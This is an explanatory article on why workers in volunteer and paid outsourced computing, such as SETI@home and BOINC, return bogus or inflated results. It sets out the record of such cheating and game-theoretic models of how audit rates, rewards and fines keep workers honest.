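# Rational cheating in outsourced computation: why workers return bogus results, and how checks and incentives keep them honest

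## What is outsourced computation, and who takes part in it?

Outsourced computation means sending computing work over a network to machines that belong to somebody else. One party, the master, splits a large job into tasks. Other parties, the workers, each run a task on their own hardware and return a result. Since the mid-1990s, people have used it to hunt for prime numbers, simulate proteins, model the climate and search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial technology. Companies now pay for it as well.

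Outsourced computation is vulnerable to cheating because the master receives an answer without seeing how the worker got it. A worker who sends back an invented answer, known as a bogus result, saves the time and electricity the task requires and still collects the reward if nobody notices. Rational cheating means returning bogus results because the worker gains more that way than by computing. It is studied in both computer security and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose.

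### One task, from the server and back

SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, gave tasks to volunteers from 1999 to 2020. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, describe how it made them. A recorder at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico stored a 2.5 MHz-wide slice of the radio spectrum, centred near the frequency at which hydrogen emits. The recordings went to Berkeley, at first on tapes and later on disk drives. A program there split the spectrum into 256 narrow bands and each band into overlapping pieces 107 seconds long. Each piece, called a workunit, made one task.

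Each volunteer installed a client, a program that downloaded a workunit from the server and searched it. The signal from a transmitter on a rotating planet drifts in frequency, so the client corrected the data for one possible drift rate after another (31,555 of them in 2002, up to 123,000 in later versions) and looked for spikes, pulses and similar patterns at fifteen frequency resolutions. It then sent back a list of at most thirty detections. The server normally gave the same workunit to a second volunteer's computer and accepted the two lists if they agreed. Volunteers earned credit for finished work, and public leader boards ranked them by credit.

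Outsourced computation is hard to check mostly because the answer is so small compared with the work needed to produce it. In 2002, according to *Seti@home*, the team's earlier article in *Communications of the ACM*, a worker downloaded a 350-kilobyte workunit and performed 3.9 trillion arithmetic operations on it, which took about ten hours on a 500 MHz Pentium II. The worker then uploaded a one-kilobyte answer, which was all the master saw of the computation.

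It is also hard to tell from the kilobyte whether the computer did the work. The team set its thresholds so that random noise alone would produce about one detection of each type per workunit. An honest report on an empty patch of sky is therefore a few unremarkable numbers, and an invented list can look just like it. The client also returned the best candidate of each type even when it fell below the threshold, so the master could compare results if another computer had analysed the same data.

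The master cannot trust the results its own program reports either, because the program runs on the worker's machine. *Seti@home* points out that a user can run the client under a debugger, study its logic and extract any encryption key hidden inside it. In 2005 the Seti@home project moved to BOINC, a general platform for this kind of computing, which also lets volunteers substitute versions of the program they compiled themselves. Many did so for good reasons, and the project adopted some of their faster versions.

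### Volunteers and paid workers

*BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) defines volunteer computing as the use of consumer devices for high-throughput scientific computing, where jobs are independent and run in large batches, and the overall rate of completion matters more than the speed of any one job. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), which looks for very large primes of a special form, started in 1996. Distributed.net followed in 1997 and broke ciphers by trying key after key. SETI@home opened in May 1999 and peaked at about one million active participants. With the BOINC software, whose first project launched in 2004, new projects no longer had to write their own client and server. A volunteer installs one program and chooses which projects it works on.

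Volunteer computing attracts scientists because of its price. Anderson estimated that a typical project spends on the order of $100,000 a year and that several get about one petaFLOPS for it, which is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. The same capacity from Amazon's cloud would have cost $42 million. Volunteers cover most of the difference by buying the machines and paying for the electricity. The drawback is that the computers are, in Anderson's words, "anonymous and untrusted".

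Volunteer computing had shrunk considerably by 2026. Anderson counted about 700,000 active devices in 2018, with a combined throughput of 93 petaFLOPS. In August 2026 BOINC had 25,314 active participants with 130,853 computers and processed about 15 petaFLOPS. The 2018 figures cover all volunteer computing and the 2026 figures only BOINC, but most projects run on BOINC, so the decline is almost certainly real. Some projects are small, such as GPUGRID, which simulates proteins on graphics cards and had 1,754 active computers according to its *View breakdown by BOINC version* (2026). But World Community Grid's *By project* page still lists four active research projects, including a search for cancer markers, and volunteers keep founding new projects. Kessler@home, which simulates the build-up of debris in Earth orbit, launched in November 2026.

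The people who supply computing power may be volunteers or paid contractors. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro, 2013) considers both a volunteer system like SETI@home and a company that buys computing time from machines on the Internet and sells finished computations to its customers. Several companies of the second kind now exist. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reported in September 2026 that Salad, a platform based in Utah, lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics cards active each day. Two newer firms, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, are building marketplaces that pay owners of idle gaming PCs to run small AI models for other people.

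Payment gives workers a stronger reason to cheat. A volunteer who cares about the science has no reason to send a bogus result except to climb the leader board, whereas a contractor profits from every task it skips. Payment also lets the master punish cheating by withholding the reward or imposing a fine. The master can collect a fine only if there is money to take it from, such as a deposit that the worker puts up in advance. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly), can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. The distinction between volunteers and contractors is not strict, because BOINC volunteers can earn the cryptocurrency Gridcoin.

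### Why checking can cost as much as computing

The obvious way to check a result is to repeat the task. Researchers call the master's own check of a returned result an audit, and a full repeat takes as much computation as the original task. In the twelve months from July 2001, SETI@home's participants processed 221 million workunits. Redoing one in a hundred would have taken the team about 22 million hours on a PC of the day, or about 2,500 PCs running continuously for a year, and a project with that much spare computing power would have had less need for volunteers.

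Some tasks take far less work to check than to do. In a search for a secret key, the master gives each worker a block of candidate keys. When a worker reports a key, the master can check it by trying that single key and seeing whether the message decrypts. Fernández Anta and colleagues assume in their model that verifying an answer takes less work than computing it. They cite as an example the NP-complete problems, whose solutions are quick to check and, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. In their model, a master that finds a result to be wrong still does not have the right one.

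Negative results in key search are harder to check. Nearly every block contains no key, so the honest report is nearly always "nothing here", and the master can confirm it only by searching the whole block again. A worker who never searches and always reports nothing will almost always be right. Anderson raises the same difficulty about testing whether numbers are prime, where one answer is so common that a cheater could return it every time. He recommends that the program also output intermediate values, which a lazy worker cannot guess.

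Simulations are hard to check for a different reason. A worker who simulates a protein's motion returns its final state, and no quick test shows that the calculation leads to that state. Anderson suggests checking that the simulation conserved energy and that the final configuration is stable. These tests would catch a careless fabrication, but a wrong result can pass both. Comparing two workers' results is also difficult, because processors differ in how they round the last digits. In many physical simulations these small differences grow until two honest workers return clearly different answers, so disagreement alone does not prove cheating.

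### Four kinds of worker

An honest worker computes the task whatever the incentives are. A rational worker computes or cheats, depending on which has the higher expected payoff. A malicious worker wants the master to accept a wrong answer and will give up some of its own payoff to achieve this. A faulty worker tries to compute correctly but fails. Korpela and colleagues attribute some wrong results to overheating, overclocking (running a processor faster than its maker intended) and bugs in particular versions of the program, and others to volunteers who wanted credit for jobs they had not done.

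A master cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the worker was rational, malicious or faulty, but a fine affects each kind differently. The threat of a fine can deter a rational worker from cheating. A malicious worker may accept the fine in order to do harm. A faulty worker, such as the owner of an overheating PC, would be fined despite having done the whole task and not knowing that anything had gone wrong.

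Traditional work on distributed computing labels each machine good or bad in advance. Fernández Anta and colleagues instead let the workers choose whether to cheat, and assume that all of them are rational. They set aside malice and accidental errors, and treat the chance of guessing a correct answer without doing the work as negligible. Economists study a related difficulty as the principal–agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort that it cannot observe. Fernández Anta and colleagues argue that effort is not hidden in their model, because the master can learn exactly what each worker did by verifying the answers. That holds only if a wrong answer always means cheating and a right one always means work. With faulty machines, or with tasks like key search where an answer given without doing the work is usually right, the master can check the answer, but this may not show whether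 the worker cheated.

### The game theory

Two friends, Ana and Ben, want to spend the evening together, but Ana prefers a concert and Ben a football match. They cannot talk beforehand. In each cell of the table, the first number is Ana's payoff, a measure of how much she values that outcome, and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben goes to the concert | Ben goes to the match |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes to the concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
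| **Ana goes to the match** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

A player using a pure strategy takes one action with certainty, while a player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with fixed probabilities. A player who is unsure what an opponent will do can judge an action by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. If Ben goes to the concert with probability 1/4, Ana's expected value is 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 for the concert and 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 for the match.

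A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. One is for both friends to go to the concert, since Ana would drop from 3 to 0 by leaving, and Ben from 1 to 0. Another is for both to go to the match. There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which Ana picks the concert with probability 3/4 and Ben picks it with probability 1/4. Each then expects the same payoff from either place, so neither gains by changing. But they meet only 3/8 of the time, and each expects 0.75, which is less than either would get from always meeting at the place they like less.

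The game has three equilibria, so the theory alone does not predict what Ana and Ben will do. This would be a serious problem for a master, because honest work might be only one of several stable outcomes. Fernández Anta and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which the game has a unique equilibrium, and put correctness ahead of the savings a looser design might bring.

Commitment can also settle the matter. Suppose Ana buys a concert ticket that she cannot return and leaves Ben a note with the receipt. His best reply is now to come to the concert, and she gets 3. Just telling him she planned to go would have been weaker, since Ben could have hoped she would give in. A player can also commit to a probability. For example, a master can bind itself, before any worker chooses, to audit a given share of results. It has to bind itself because a master that expected honest answers would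 rather save itself the work of auditing.

### Notation

Seven quantities recur in the models of master and worker, and each has one letter.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r* | reward that the master pays for an accepted result |
| *c* | worker's cost of computing the task |
| *f* | fine for a worker whom the master catches cheating |
| *p* | probability that the master audits a result |
| *v* | master's cost of one audit |
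| *L* | master's loss from accepting a wrong answer |
| *q* | chance that a lazy guess is right |

For a SETI@home workunit in 2002, *c* was ten hours of a home computer's time and the electricity it used, *r* was a little credit on a leader board, and *f* could hardly be more than the loss of that credit. If the audit repeated the whole computation, *v* was also ten hours. *L* was small, because one badly analysed workunit barely affected the search and the telescope would eventually scan the same point in the sky again. A company that sells results to customers faces a larger *L*, and its workers have more to gain from *r*. Whether they cheat depends on how large *p* and *f* are relative to *c*.

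## How often do volunteers return bogus results, and why?

Nobody knows the true rate, because a master can count only the bogus results it detects. The fullest record comes from SETI@home, whose staff found signs of tampering in fewer than 1 percent of workunits between 1999 and 2001. The people responsible seem mostly to have wanted a higher place on the leader board.

### Forged results at SETI@home

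By December 1999, seven months after SETI@home opened, its staff were already dealing with forged results. Patch-free-Processing's *Quotations December 1999* (2001) collects their newsgroup postings from that month. Some volunteers were sending the same finished result back more than once, and others altered a result's header, the descriptive data at the top of the file. Eric Korpela, who wrote the client's scientific code, explained that the server checked for each trick immediately and again in a slower pass. The immediate check for duplicates caught only copies that arrived within a certain period, while the slower one found every copy but was running well behind. The server also applied a time limit of 600 seconds to decide whether an unusually fast workunit counted, since an ordinary PC needed hours.

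Some forgers worked on a larger scale. Knight (2000), in *Eccentrica Gallumbits Gone, Team Mac Observer Returns to #20*, reported that SETI@home had removed a team from its rankings for apparent cheating after the team suddenly entered the top twenty. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) describes a patched client, a copy of the official program that an outsider had altered, which did no computation and returned bogus results.

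Korpela thought the most likely forgery was a null result, a report that the workunit contained nothing of interest. That forgery is also the most likely to damage the search. Chief scientist Dan Werthimer said the team would check the data itself if a volunteer ever claimed to have found ET (Britt and Lloyd, 2001, *SETI@home Hacked, Crypto-Jocks to the Rescue*). A null report would not prompt such a check, so a real transmission in a skipped workunit could go unnoticed. Korpela said most of the project's duplicate processing was meant to avoid missing candidates.

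### The leader board as a motive

In *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, a New York Times article, Biersdorfer (2001) wrote that SETI@home's cheats seemed to want only a high place on the project's web page, and Werthimer gave the same explanation. Both inferred the motive from the behaviour, but the inference is a good one, because sending in the same result twice gains a volunteer nothing except a higher score.

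Companies cared about rank too. *The SETI@Home Protocol* (Andersen, 2000), a set of notes from an MIT reading group on a talk by David Molnar of Harvard, reports that Microsoft released its own version of the client for Windows NT to improve its ranking, and that SETI@home asked it to stop distributing the program. (David Andersen is not the David Anderson who coordinated SETI@home.)

Honest volunteers valued their scores too. In the early days of BOINC, Anderson found that people who had built up credit on one project were reluctant to join another, where they would start from zero. BOINC responded by adding up each volunteer's credit across all projects.

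Projects could abolish the rankings, and Andersen's notes mention some that had done so. But the group noted that rankings help attract volunteers and keep them interested, and that malicious workers don't need rankings as a reason to forge or hide data. It is hard to say how many volunteers a project would lose. In *A brief history of BOINC*, Anderson (2022) recalls an experiment by David Toth, a professor at Merrimack College, who gave three groups of students descriptions of BOINC that stressed science, credit and competition, or community. All three worked about equally well, with roughly 5 percent of students saying they would definitely run it. However, Toth was asking newcomers about their intentions, and existing volunteers may care more about their scores.

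### What SETI@home's figures measure

Biersdorfer reported in May 2001 that fewer than 1 percent of work units appeared to show tampering, and that Anderson estimated half of the project's resources had gone into catching cheats in some months.

The 1 percent is the share of results that looked suspicious to the staff. The share that was bogus could have been higher, or lower if the staff counted results from volunteers who had done the work with altered software.

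The half refers to resources the project spent, and it doesn't show how many people cheated. Biersdorfer doesn't specify whether Anderson meant staff time or computing power. Staff time is plausible because in December 1999 four half-time employees ran the project from day to day, and Korpela did most of the database work of tracking down cheats and marking their results invalid. He also wrote that a search for pulsed signals had missed version 2.0 of the client because most of the programming effort had gone into making the client hard to patch. Computing power is also plausible, since SETI@home was sending out each workunit more than once, and a project that computes everything twice spends half its capacity on checking.

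Werthimer was much calmer than Anderson. He called the cheats a "minor nuisance" and told Britt and Lloyd that 99.99 percent of volunteers did not cheat. Both accounts can be right. SETI@home had just registered its three millionth user, and 0.01 percent of three million is 300 people. Volunteers processed 221 million workunits a year from July 2001, so 1 percent would be about 2.2 million bogus results, or about twenty a day from each of the 300. An honest PC finished two or three a day, but a client that computes nothing could easily send twenty. Werthimer was probably using 99.99 percent loosely, but a few hundred people could have produced all the tampering that the staff saw.

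### Faster clients that gave different answers

Some volunteers altered the client to do the work faster rather than to avoid it. Andersen's notes mention several such clients that were faster than the official one but less accurate. Their developers had not released the source code of their changes. Belenkiy and colleagues describe an "optimized" client whose outputs looked no different from genuine ones, although the official program could not reproduce them.

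Running a faster client wasn't clearly cheating, since the volunteer still spent electricity on the search and may have believed the answers were right. The staff objected because they could not know whether they were. Matt Lebofsky, who worked on the server, complained in December 1999 that the author of one patch refused to make it identify itself, so the project could not tell which results came from it. If the patch had a numerical error, nobody could remove the affected results.

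A volunteer with a faster client spends less than *c* on computation and gets the right answer with a probability *q* that may be close to 1. A volunteer who invents a result does almost no computation and, on most tasks, has a *q* near zero. Belenkiy and colleagues use the optimized SETI@home client as their example of a method that takes less computation but is right only some of the time. A master may find this method harder to catch than an invented result, because an audit can't detect it when the answer is right.

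SETI@home could also remove the reason for patching by speeding up its own client. Korpela planned to build the next one on FFTW, a fast library for the Fourier transforms that take up much of the search, and said it was faster than the patch. BOINC lets volunteers run versions they build themselves. They list these versions in a configuration file, and the client sends that information to the server. The project can then identify results from unofficial software, as Lebofsky had wanted, though it still relies on volunteers to describe their software accurately. Projects that allow such versions usually supply reference jobs with known outputs, so that volunteers can test their versions before using them.

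### Inflated claims for credit

A volunteer can also return a good result but exaggerate how much work it took. This was possible in BOINC because it awards credit for the amount of computation instead of the number of jobs, since its jobs vary greatly in size. According to *how claimed credit determined*, a posting on the Einstein@home site, the early system calculated the claim by multiplying the computer's benchmark score by the processor time it had spent. The score combined two standard speed tests, Whetstone for arithmetic with decimals and Dhrystone for whole numbers.

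Both the score and the time came from the volunteer's machine. A contributor to *what is claimed vs granted credit*, a discussion on the Overclockers forum, recalls altered BOINC clients that reported abnormally high benchmarks. Doubling the benchmark doubled the claimed credit. This cheat raises *r* but does not change *c*, so it does not harm the science, but honest volunteers fall in the rankings.

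Anderson redesigned the credit system, mainly so that a job would earn about the same credit on an ordinary processor as on a graphics card, but also to resist cheating. If every job does the same computation, the project now times one on a computer of known speed and grants the corresponding credit for each. If a program repeats the same loop an unpredictable number of times, the project sets a fixed credit per repetition. Neither method relies on the volunteer's benchmark.

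For other programs, the server starts from the peak FLOP count, which is the job's run time multiplied by the number of processors it uses and their maximum speed, summed over each kind of processor. This overstates the work, because real programs run below maximum speed, and some computers fall much further below it than others. The server therefore adjusts for differences between versions of the program, taking the most efficient one as the standard. It also compares each computer's past claims with the average for that version and scales its claims accordingly. A computer that always reports twice its true speed gains nothing once the server has enough of its history.

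When several computers run copies of the same job, the server takes a weighted average of the credit they claim, which reduces the effect of outliers, and grants each of them that amount. It grants credit only for results that pass validation, so a volunteer gets nothing for an invented answer that the check rejects, however much they claim.

The new system, which volunteers call CreditNew, did not end the inflation. In *CreditNew based on CPU time*, yoyo (2021) told BOINC's developers how cheats got around it on programs that use several processor cores. They ran an eight-core job on one core, which took up to eight times as long. A server that still multiplied the run time by eight cores would then compute a claim up to eight times too high. After one or two jobs, they registered a new computer and repeated this, presumably before the server had enough history to correct the claims. yoyo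 suggested using processor time instead of run time, because it stays about the same however many cores share the job.

Anderson admits he is not sure CreditNew ever worked exactly as he intended, and says it was "wildly unpopular" with people who obsessed about credit. He also writes that nobody ever found a specific problem with it, but yoyo's report seems to describe one.

### Measured error rates

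*Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006), the first study to measure how often home computers return wrong results, appeared seven years after SETI@home's launch. It used XtremLab, a BOINC project that measured the spare processing power of volunteers' computers. The project's program did arithmetic continuously, recorded the number of completed operations every ten seconds, and uploaded a file of these counts every ten minutes. The team collected 2.2 million files from about 4,400 computers between April and July 2006, and focused on the roughly 600 that had each contributed more than a week of processor time.

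Kondo and colleagues counted a file as wrong if its format was broken or its numbers fell outside the range a real computer could produce. About 35 percent of the computers returned at least one wrong file in the three months, but the average error rate was only 0.22 percent. The worst computer got nearly 10 percent of its files wrong. Among the computers that made errors, the worst tenth, about twenty machines, produced 70 percent of all errors.

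The team could not say how many of these errors came from cheating. It thought faulty file transfers were an unlikely cause, because BOINC checks that each upload is complete. The remaining possibilities were failing hardware, altered software and malicious users, and the team could not tell from the files which was responsible. The abstract of the published version of *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* attributes the errors to input and output failures, which suggests technical faults.

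The error rates also suggest that many of the volunteers whose computers made errors weren't cheating. Half of those computers got no more than about one file in 700 wrong. A volunteer who cheats to save effort or gain credit has no reason to do it that rarely, since the saving would be tiny. Any deliberate cheats in the sample were more likely to be running the twenty or so worst machines, though a computer with a failing disk would look much the same.

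The 0.22 percent figure is not a good estimate of errors from all causes because, as Kondo and colleagues acknowledge, their checks could not detect a wrong file whose format and numbers looked reasonable. A competent forger would produce such a file, so the study is much better evidence about unreliable computers than about dishonest people.

### When credit became worth money

Several companies tried to build businesses on volunteers' computers around 2000. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with David Anderson*, Anderson names Popular Power, United Devices and Entropia, and says they all changed focus or went out of business. Ubero, another venture of the time, offered participants cash or credit. Biersdorfer quotes Armin Lenz, a former executive in the industry, who predicted that any incentive, whether "stats, money or giveaways", would invite cheating, but gave no figures. Anderson says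 later ventures of this kind failed because buyers generally did not want to send private data to strangers' home computers. He does not blame cheating.

The amounts at stake were often small. Anderson puts the value of a home computer's processor time at a dollar or two a month. Charity Engine, a company that sold computing power from BOINC volunteers, didn't pay them such small sums but gave them a ticket in a large-prize lottery for each hour of processor time. A cheat could still have gained by faking hours, especially by saving electricity on many machines at once.

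Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency that Rob Halförd created in 2013, pays BOINC volunteers according to the credit records that projects publish, so an inflated claim can earn coins as well as rank. The coins also give people a reason to steal. In August 2017 security researchers demonstrated an attack on Gridcoin that exposed users' email addresses and let an attacker steal other users' work.

There is no good evidence that Gridcoin's launch in 2013 increased cheating. Volunteers were already inflating their benchmarks when credit earned them only status. yoyo's complaint came eight years after the launch, but it does not mention money as the motive. A fair comparison would need cheating rates from the same projects before and after 2013, with the same checks throughout, and the accounts from SETI@home, XtremLab and yoyo do not include them.

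### Cheating that left no trace

SETI@home's early duplicate check and time limit caught careless cheats who sent the same file twice or returned results too quickly. A volunteer who made up new numbers for each workunit, waited a few hours and reported nothing remarkable would have passed both checks. Comparing answers from several volunteers makes this kind of cheating much harder, but it exposes an invented answer only when another volunteer returns a different one. Anderson told Biersdorfer that it was "really, really hard" to be certain a result had come from the official program.

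The record also cannot show whether cheating became more or less common over time. SETI@home kept adding checks, so it might have caught more cheats in a given month because there were more of them or because detection had improved. Counting cheats by account does not help much, because volunteers could open new accounts after the project cancelled their old ones.

A master could estimate the rate of undetected bogus results by recomputing a random sample of accepted results on its own machines. If one SETI@home workunit in a thousand was bogus, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. At ten hours per workunit, recomputing the sample would have kept eleven PCs busy for a year. The master would still need another way to tell how many of the ten were fabricated and how many came from overheated computers.

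## When does cheating pay a rational worker?

A worker gains by cheating when it saves more than it expects to lose through audits. Fernández Anta and Georgiou modeled this comparison as a game in *Designing Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing* (2008), and a 2013 paper by Fernández Anta and colleagues extended the game to workers who collude.

### One master and one worker

The simplest version has a single worker, who either computes the task or cheats, and a master, who either audits the answer or accepts it unchecked. An audit always exposes a bogus result, and a worker who skips the computation never guesses the right answer. The master pays the reward unless an audit shows that the answer is wrong. Each cell of the table gives the worker's payoff first and the master's second. *B* is what a right answer is worth to the master.

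| | Master audits | Master does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker computes** | *r* − *c*, *B* − *r* − *v* | *r* − *c*, *B* − *r* |
| **Worker cheats** | −*f*, −*v* | *r*, −*L* − *r* |

An honest worker gets *r* − *c* whatever the master does. A cheater gets *r* if the master accepts the answer and loses *f* if the master audits it. If the master audits with probability *p*, the cheater's expected payoff is

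(1 − *p*)*r* − *pf* = *r* − *p*(*r* + *f*).

Computing is the better choice when *r* − *c* is larger than this, which means

*p* > *c* / (*r* + *f*).

The reward and the fine appear together because a cheater whom the master catches misses out on one and pays the other.

Suppose the reward is 10 and computing costs the worker 4, so an honest worker earns 6. Without a fine, the master has to audit more than 4/10 of results to make cheating unprofitable. With a fine of 30, it has to audit more than 4/40, or one in ten. At exactly one in ten, a cheater gains 10 in nine cases out of ten and loses 30 in the other, which averages 6, the same as honest work.

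Raising the reward to 20 without a fine would also lower the threshold, from 0.4 to 0.2, but the master pays the reward on every task. A fine that deters every worker costs the master nothing, because the master never has to collect it. Pham, Khouzani and Cid (2014) found in *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation* that the cheapest contract for the master that keeps a worker honest always sets the fine as high as the master can enforce.

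The threshold is higher if the master pays before it audits. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies networks in which providers run AI language models for customers. A provider can cheat by running a smaller, cheaper model than the customer paid for. Customers want their answers quickly, so the provider receives the reward on delivery and keeps it even if an audit later exposes the substitution. Only the fine deters cheating, so *p* has to exceed *c*/*f*, which in the example is 4/30, or about 0.13 instead of 0.1.

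All of this assumes that workers can't tell which results the master will audit. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which proposes a peer-to-peer market in AI answers called OIM, lists two conditions for keeping workers honest: audits must be unpredictable, and workers must have something to lose. A busy master can make its audits predictable by accident. Pham and colleagues point out that if it always audits the next result to arrive after it finishes an audit, workers may learn the pattern and compute only the tasks it is about to check. They recommend that the master pick results at random and queue them for auditing.

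### Why the master should announce its audit rate

In the formula, *p* is fixed before the worker chooses. Suppose the master instead decides whether to audit after the answer arrives, without having promised anything. If it expects the worker to be honest, it will skip the audit and save *v*, but a worker who expects no audit will cheat. A master who expects cheating will audit, as long as *v* is less than *r* + *L*, and a worker who expects an audit will compute. None of these choices is stable, so in the only equilibrium both sides choose at random.

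Each side's probability must leave the other indifferent. The worker is indifferent when the master audits with probability *c*/(*r* + *f*), as before. An audit costs the master *v* and, if the worker has cheated, saves the reward *r* and the loss *L* from a wrong answer. The master is therefore indifferent when the worker cheats with probability *v*/(*r* + *L*).

If an audit costs 5, each wrong answer causes a loss of 90 and the fine is 30, the worker cheats on 5 percent of tasks and the master audits 10 percent. The master catches a tenth of the cheating, so about 4.5 percent of the answers it accepts are wrong.

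A higher fine does not reduce cheating in this game. If the fine rises from 30 to 90, the master audits only 4 percent of results, but the worker still cheats on 5 percent of tasks. Wrong answers that get through rise slightly, to 4.8 percent of tasks. Cheating becomes rarer only if audits get cheaper or the master loses more from a cheat.

This result depends on who receives the fine. In the payoff table, the worker loses *f* but the master does not gain it. If the master kept the fine, it would have a stronger reason to audit, and the probability of cheating would fall to *v*/(*r* + *L* + *f*), or 3.8 percent with a fine of 30. A higher fine would then reduce cheating as well as audits. Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues (2015) credit fines to the master in their simulations in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Crowdsourcing Computation under Collusion*.

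In either version, some cheating remains as long as audits cost anything. Fernández Anta and colleagues show that if the master is a player in the game, complete honesty is an equilibrium only when audits are free (*v* = 0).

Their solution is for the master to commit to an audit probability *p*. The master sends *p* to the worker with the task and the payment rules, and audits with exactly that probability when the answer arrives. The message also includes a certificate, which gives the worker the information it needs to confirm that honesty is its best choice without solving the game itself.

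In the example, the master benefits a lot from committing to an audit rate. It audits about a tenth of results either way, at an average cost of 0.5 per task. If it announces the rate first, the worker computes every task. If it doesn't, the worker's cheating costs the master another 4 per task on average, plus a twentieth of *B*.

The master, however, has a reason to break its promise. After announcing an audit rate of 10 percent, it could skip the audits and save 0.5 per task. An honest worker would receive the same pay and would not notice. Pham and colleagues propose a cryptographic protocol to hold both sides to the contract. Without this kind of protection, the worker has to trust the master to keep auditing honest work.

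### Paying for every result or only for audited ones

So far the master has paid for every result it did not find to be wrong. It could instead pay only for results that pass an audit. An honest worker then expects *pr* − *c*, and a cheater expects −*pf*. Honesty beats cheating above the same threshold, *c*/(*r* + *f*), but a worker will accept the task only if it expects to earn more than the task costs. That requires *p* > *c*/*r*, which is 0.4 in the example. The fine no longer affects the audit rate the master needs, because any rate high enough to make the task worth accepting also makes computing better than cheating.

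The master makes four times as many audits but pays far fewer rewards. Paying for every result costs it *r* + *vc*/(*r* + *f*) per task, which is 10 + 0.1*v* in the example. Paying only after a passed audit costs *c* + *vc*/*r*, which is 4 + 0.4*v*. The two are equal at *v* = 20. In general, according to Theorem 3 of Fernández Anta and colleagues, paying only for audited results is cheaper when

*v* < *r*(*r*/*c* − 1)(*r*/*f* + 1).

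If an audit costs 5, the master spends 6 per task instead of 10.5. The saving comes from the worker's average pay, which falls from 10 to just over 4, barely above the cost of computing. Fernández Anta and colleagues assume that a worker accepts any task with a positive expected profit, but real workers may have better offers. Pham and colleagues allow for this by adding a minimum profit that the worker could earn elsewhere.

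Theorem 3 takes the reward as given. If the master can choose the reward and no worker can earn more elsewhere, the master could pay 4 for every result and audit 4/34 of them (about 12 percent). That costs less than paying 10 only for audited results.

Pham and colleagues consider a contract with two rewards, one for a result that passes an audit and a lower one for a result the master did not check. The higher reward is the most the master can afford to pay at once. They compare the contract to a lottery, because a worker has a small chance of high pay and otherwise gets less than the task costs. The table gives the costs when the highest reward is 10, the fine is 30 and an audit costs 5. The audit rates are thresholds, so a master would audit slightly more often.

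| Payment | Audit rate | Master's cost per task | Worker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for every result | 10% | 10.50 | 6 |
| 10 after a passed audit, otherwise nothing | 40% | 6.00 | 0 |
| 4 for every result | 11.8% | 4.59 | 0 |
| 10 after a passed audit, 3.33 without an audit | 10% | 4.50 | 0 |

The 4.50 follows from the conditions that Pham and colleagues impose on the contract. Their printed formula for its total cost gives 3.90, which must be an error, because the total cannot be less than the 4 the master pays the worker on average.

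If the master can afford larger rewards, paying only for audited results becomes cheap again. A reward of 100 for one result in twenty-five covers the worker's cost of 4 per task on average, though the worker goes unpaid for the other 96 percent of its work. The audits add only 0.20 per task.

### Lucky guesses and shortcuts

The threshold rises when a worker has a fair chance of giving the right answer without doing the computation. If a guess is right with probability *q*, the master catches it only when it audits the result and the guess is wrong, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*). Honesty then requires

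*p*(1 − *q*) > *c* / (*r* + *f*).

With the fine at 30, the necessary audit rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent if a guess is right half the time. At *q* = 0.9, the master must audit every result just to make the worker indifferent between computing and guessing.

Belenkiy and colleagues met this problem while designing a system of electronic cash. The bank wanted to pay users to check whether coins were valid, which takes a lot of computation. Most coins are valid, so a lazy user can answer "valid" every time. If 99 percent of coins are good, the reward and fine together must exceed 400, a hundred times the cost of the work, even if the bank rechecks every coin, which would leave it no reason to outsource the checking.

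A worker may also have a shortcut that costs something but is right more often than a guess, like the faster SETI@home clients that gave slightly different answers. The worker then saves only the difference in cost, so *c* in the formula becomes that difference. Suppose a shortcut costs 3 instead of 4 and is right 90 percent of the time. The saving is 1 and the chance of an error is 0.1, so the master has to audit 25 percent of results. If an equally accurate shortcut costs 1, the master has to audit 75 percent. Pham and colleagues measure how tempting a shortcut is by dividing the saving by the chance of an error. The master has to set its audit rate against the most tempting shortcut, but often can't because it may not know which shortcuts its workers have found.

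A similar problem arises in markets for AI answers. A smaller model's answer may closely resemble a larger model's, and according to *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, even two honest runs can differ if they use different hardware. An auditor who repeats the work can therefore still miss a substitution, which has the same effect as a high *q*. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) describes honesty as hardest to enforce in networks that audit samples of such work.

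If the computation is exactly repeatable, the master can lower *q* by asking for intermediate values, as Anderson recommends, or for a short digest of them.

### Fines for a master that does not know the worker's costs

The formula for *p* requires the master to know *c*, which differs between workers. One worker may have an old computer and expensive electricity, and another may have a new graphics card that would otherwise sit idle. Belenkiy and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the fine so high that cheating earns nothing on average, even if it is free. If the chance of catching a cheater is *P* = *p*(1 − *q*), this requires

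*f* / *r* ≥ (1 − *P*) / *P*.

An honest worker still profits at any computing cost below the reward, so it prefers to do the computation. The condition is the earlier formula with *c* set to *r*, the highest cost at which anyone would take the job.

A master who doesn't know the worker's cost has to set a larger fine. With a 10 percent chance of catching a cheater, the fine has to be nine times the reward, or 90 in the example, whereas a master who knew that *c* was 4 could set it at 30. With a 1 percent chance, the fine has to be 99 times the reward.

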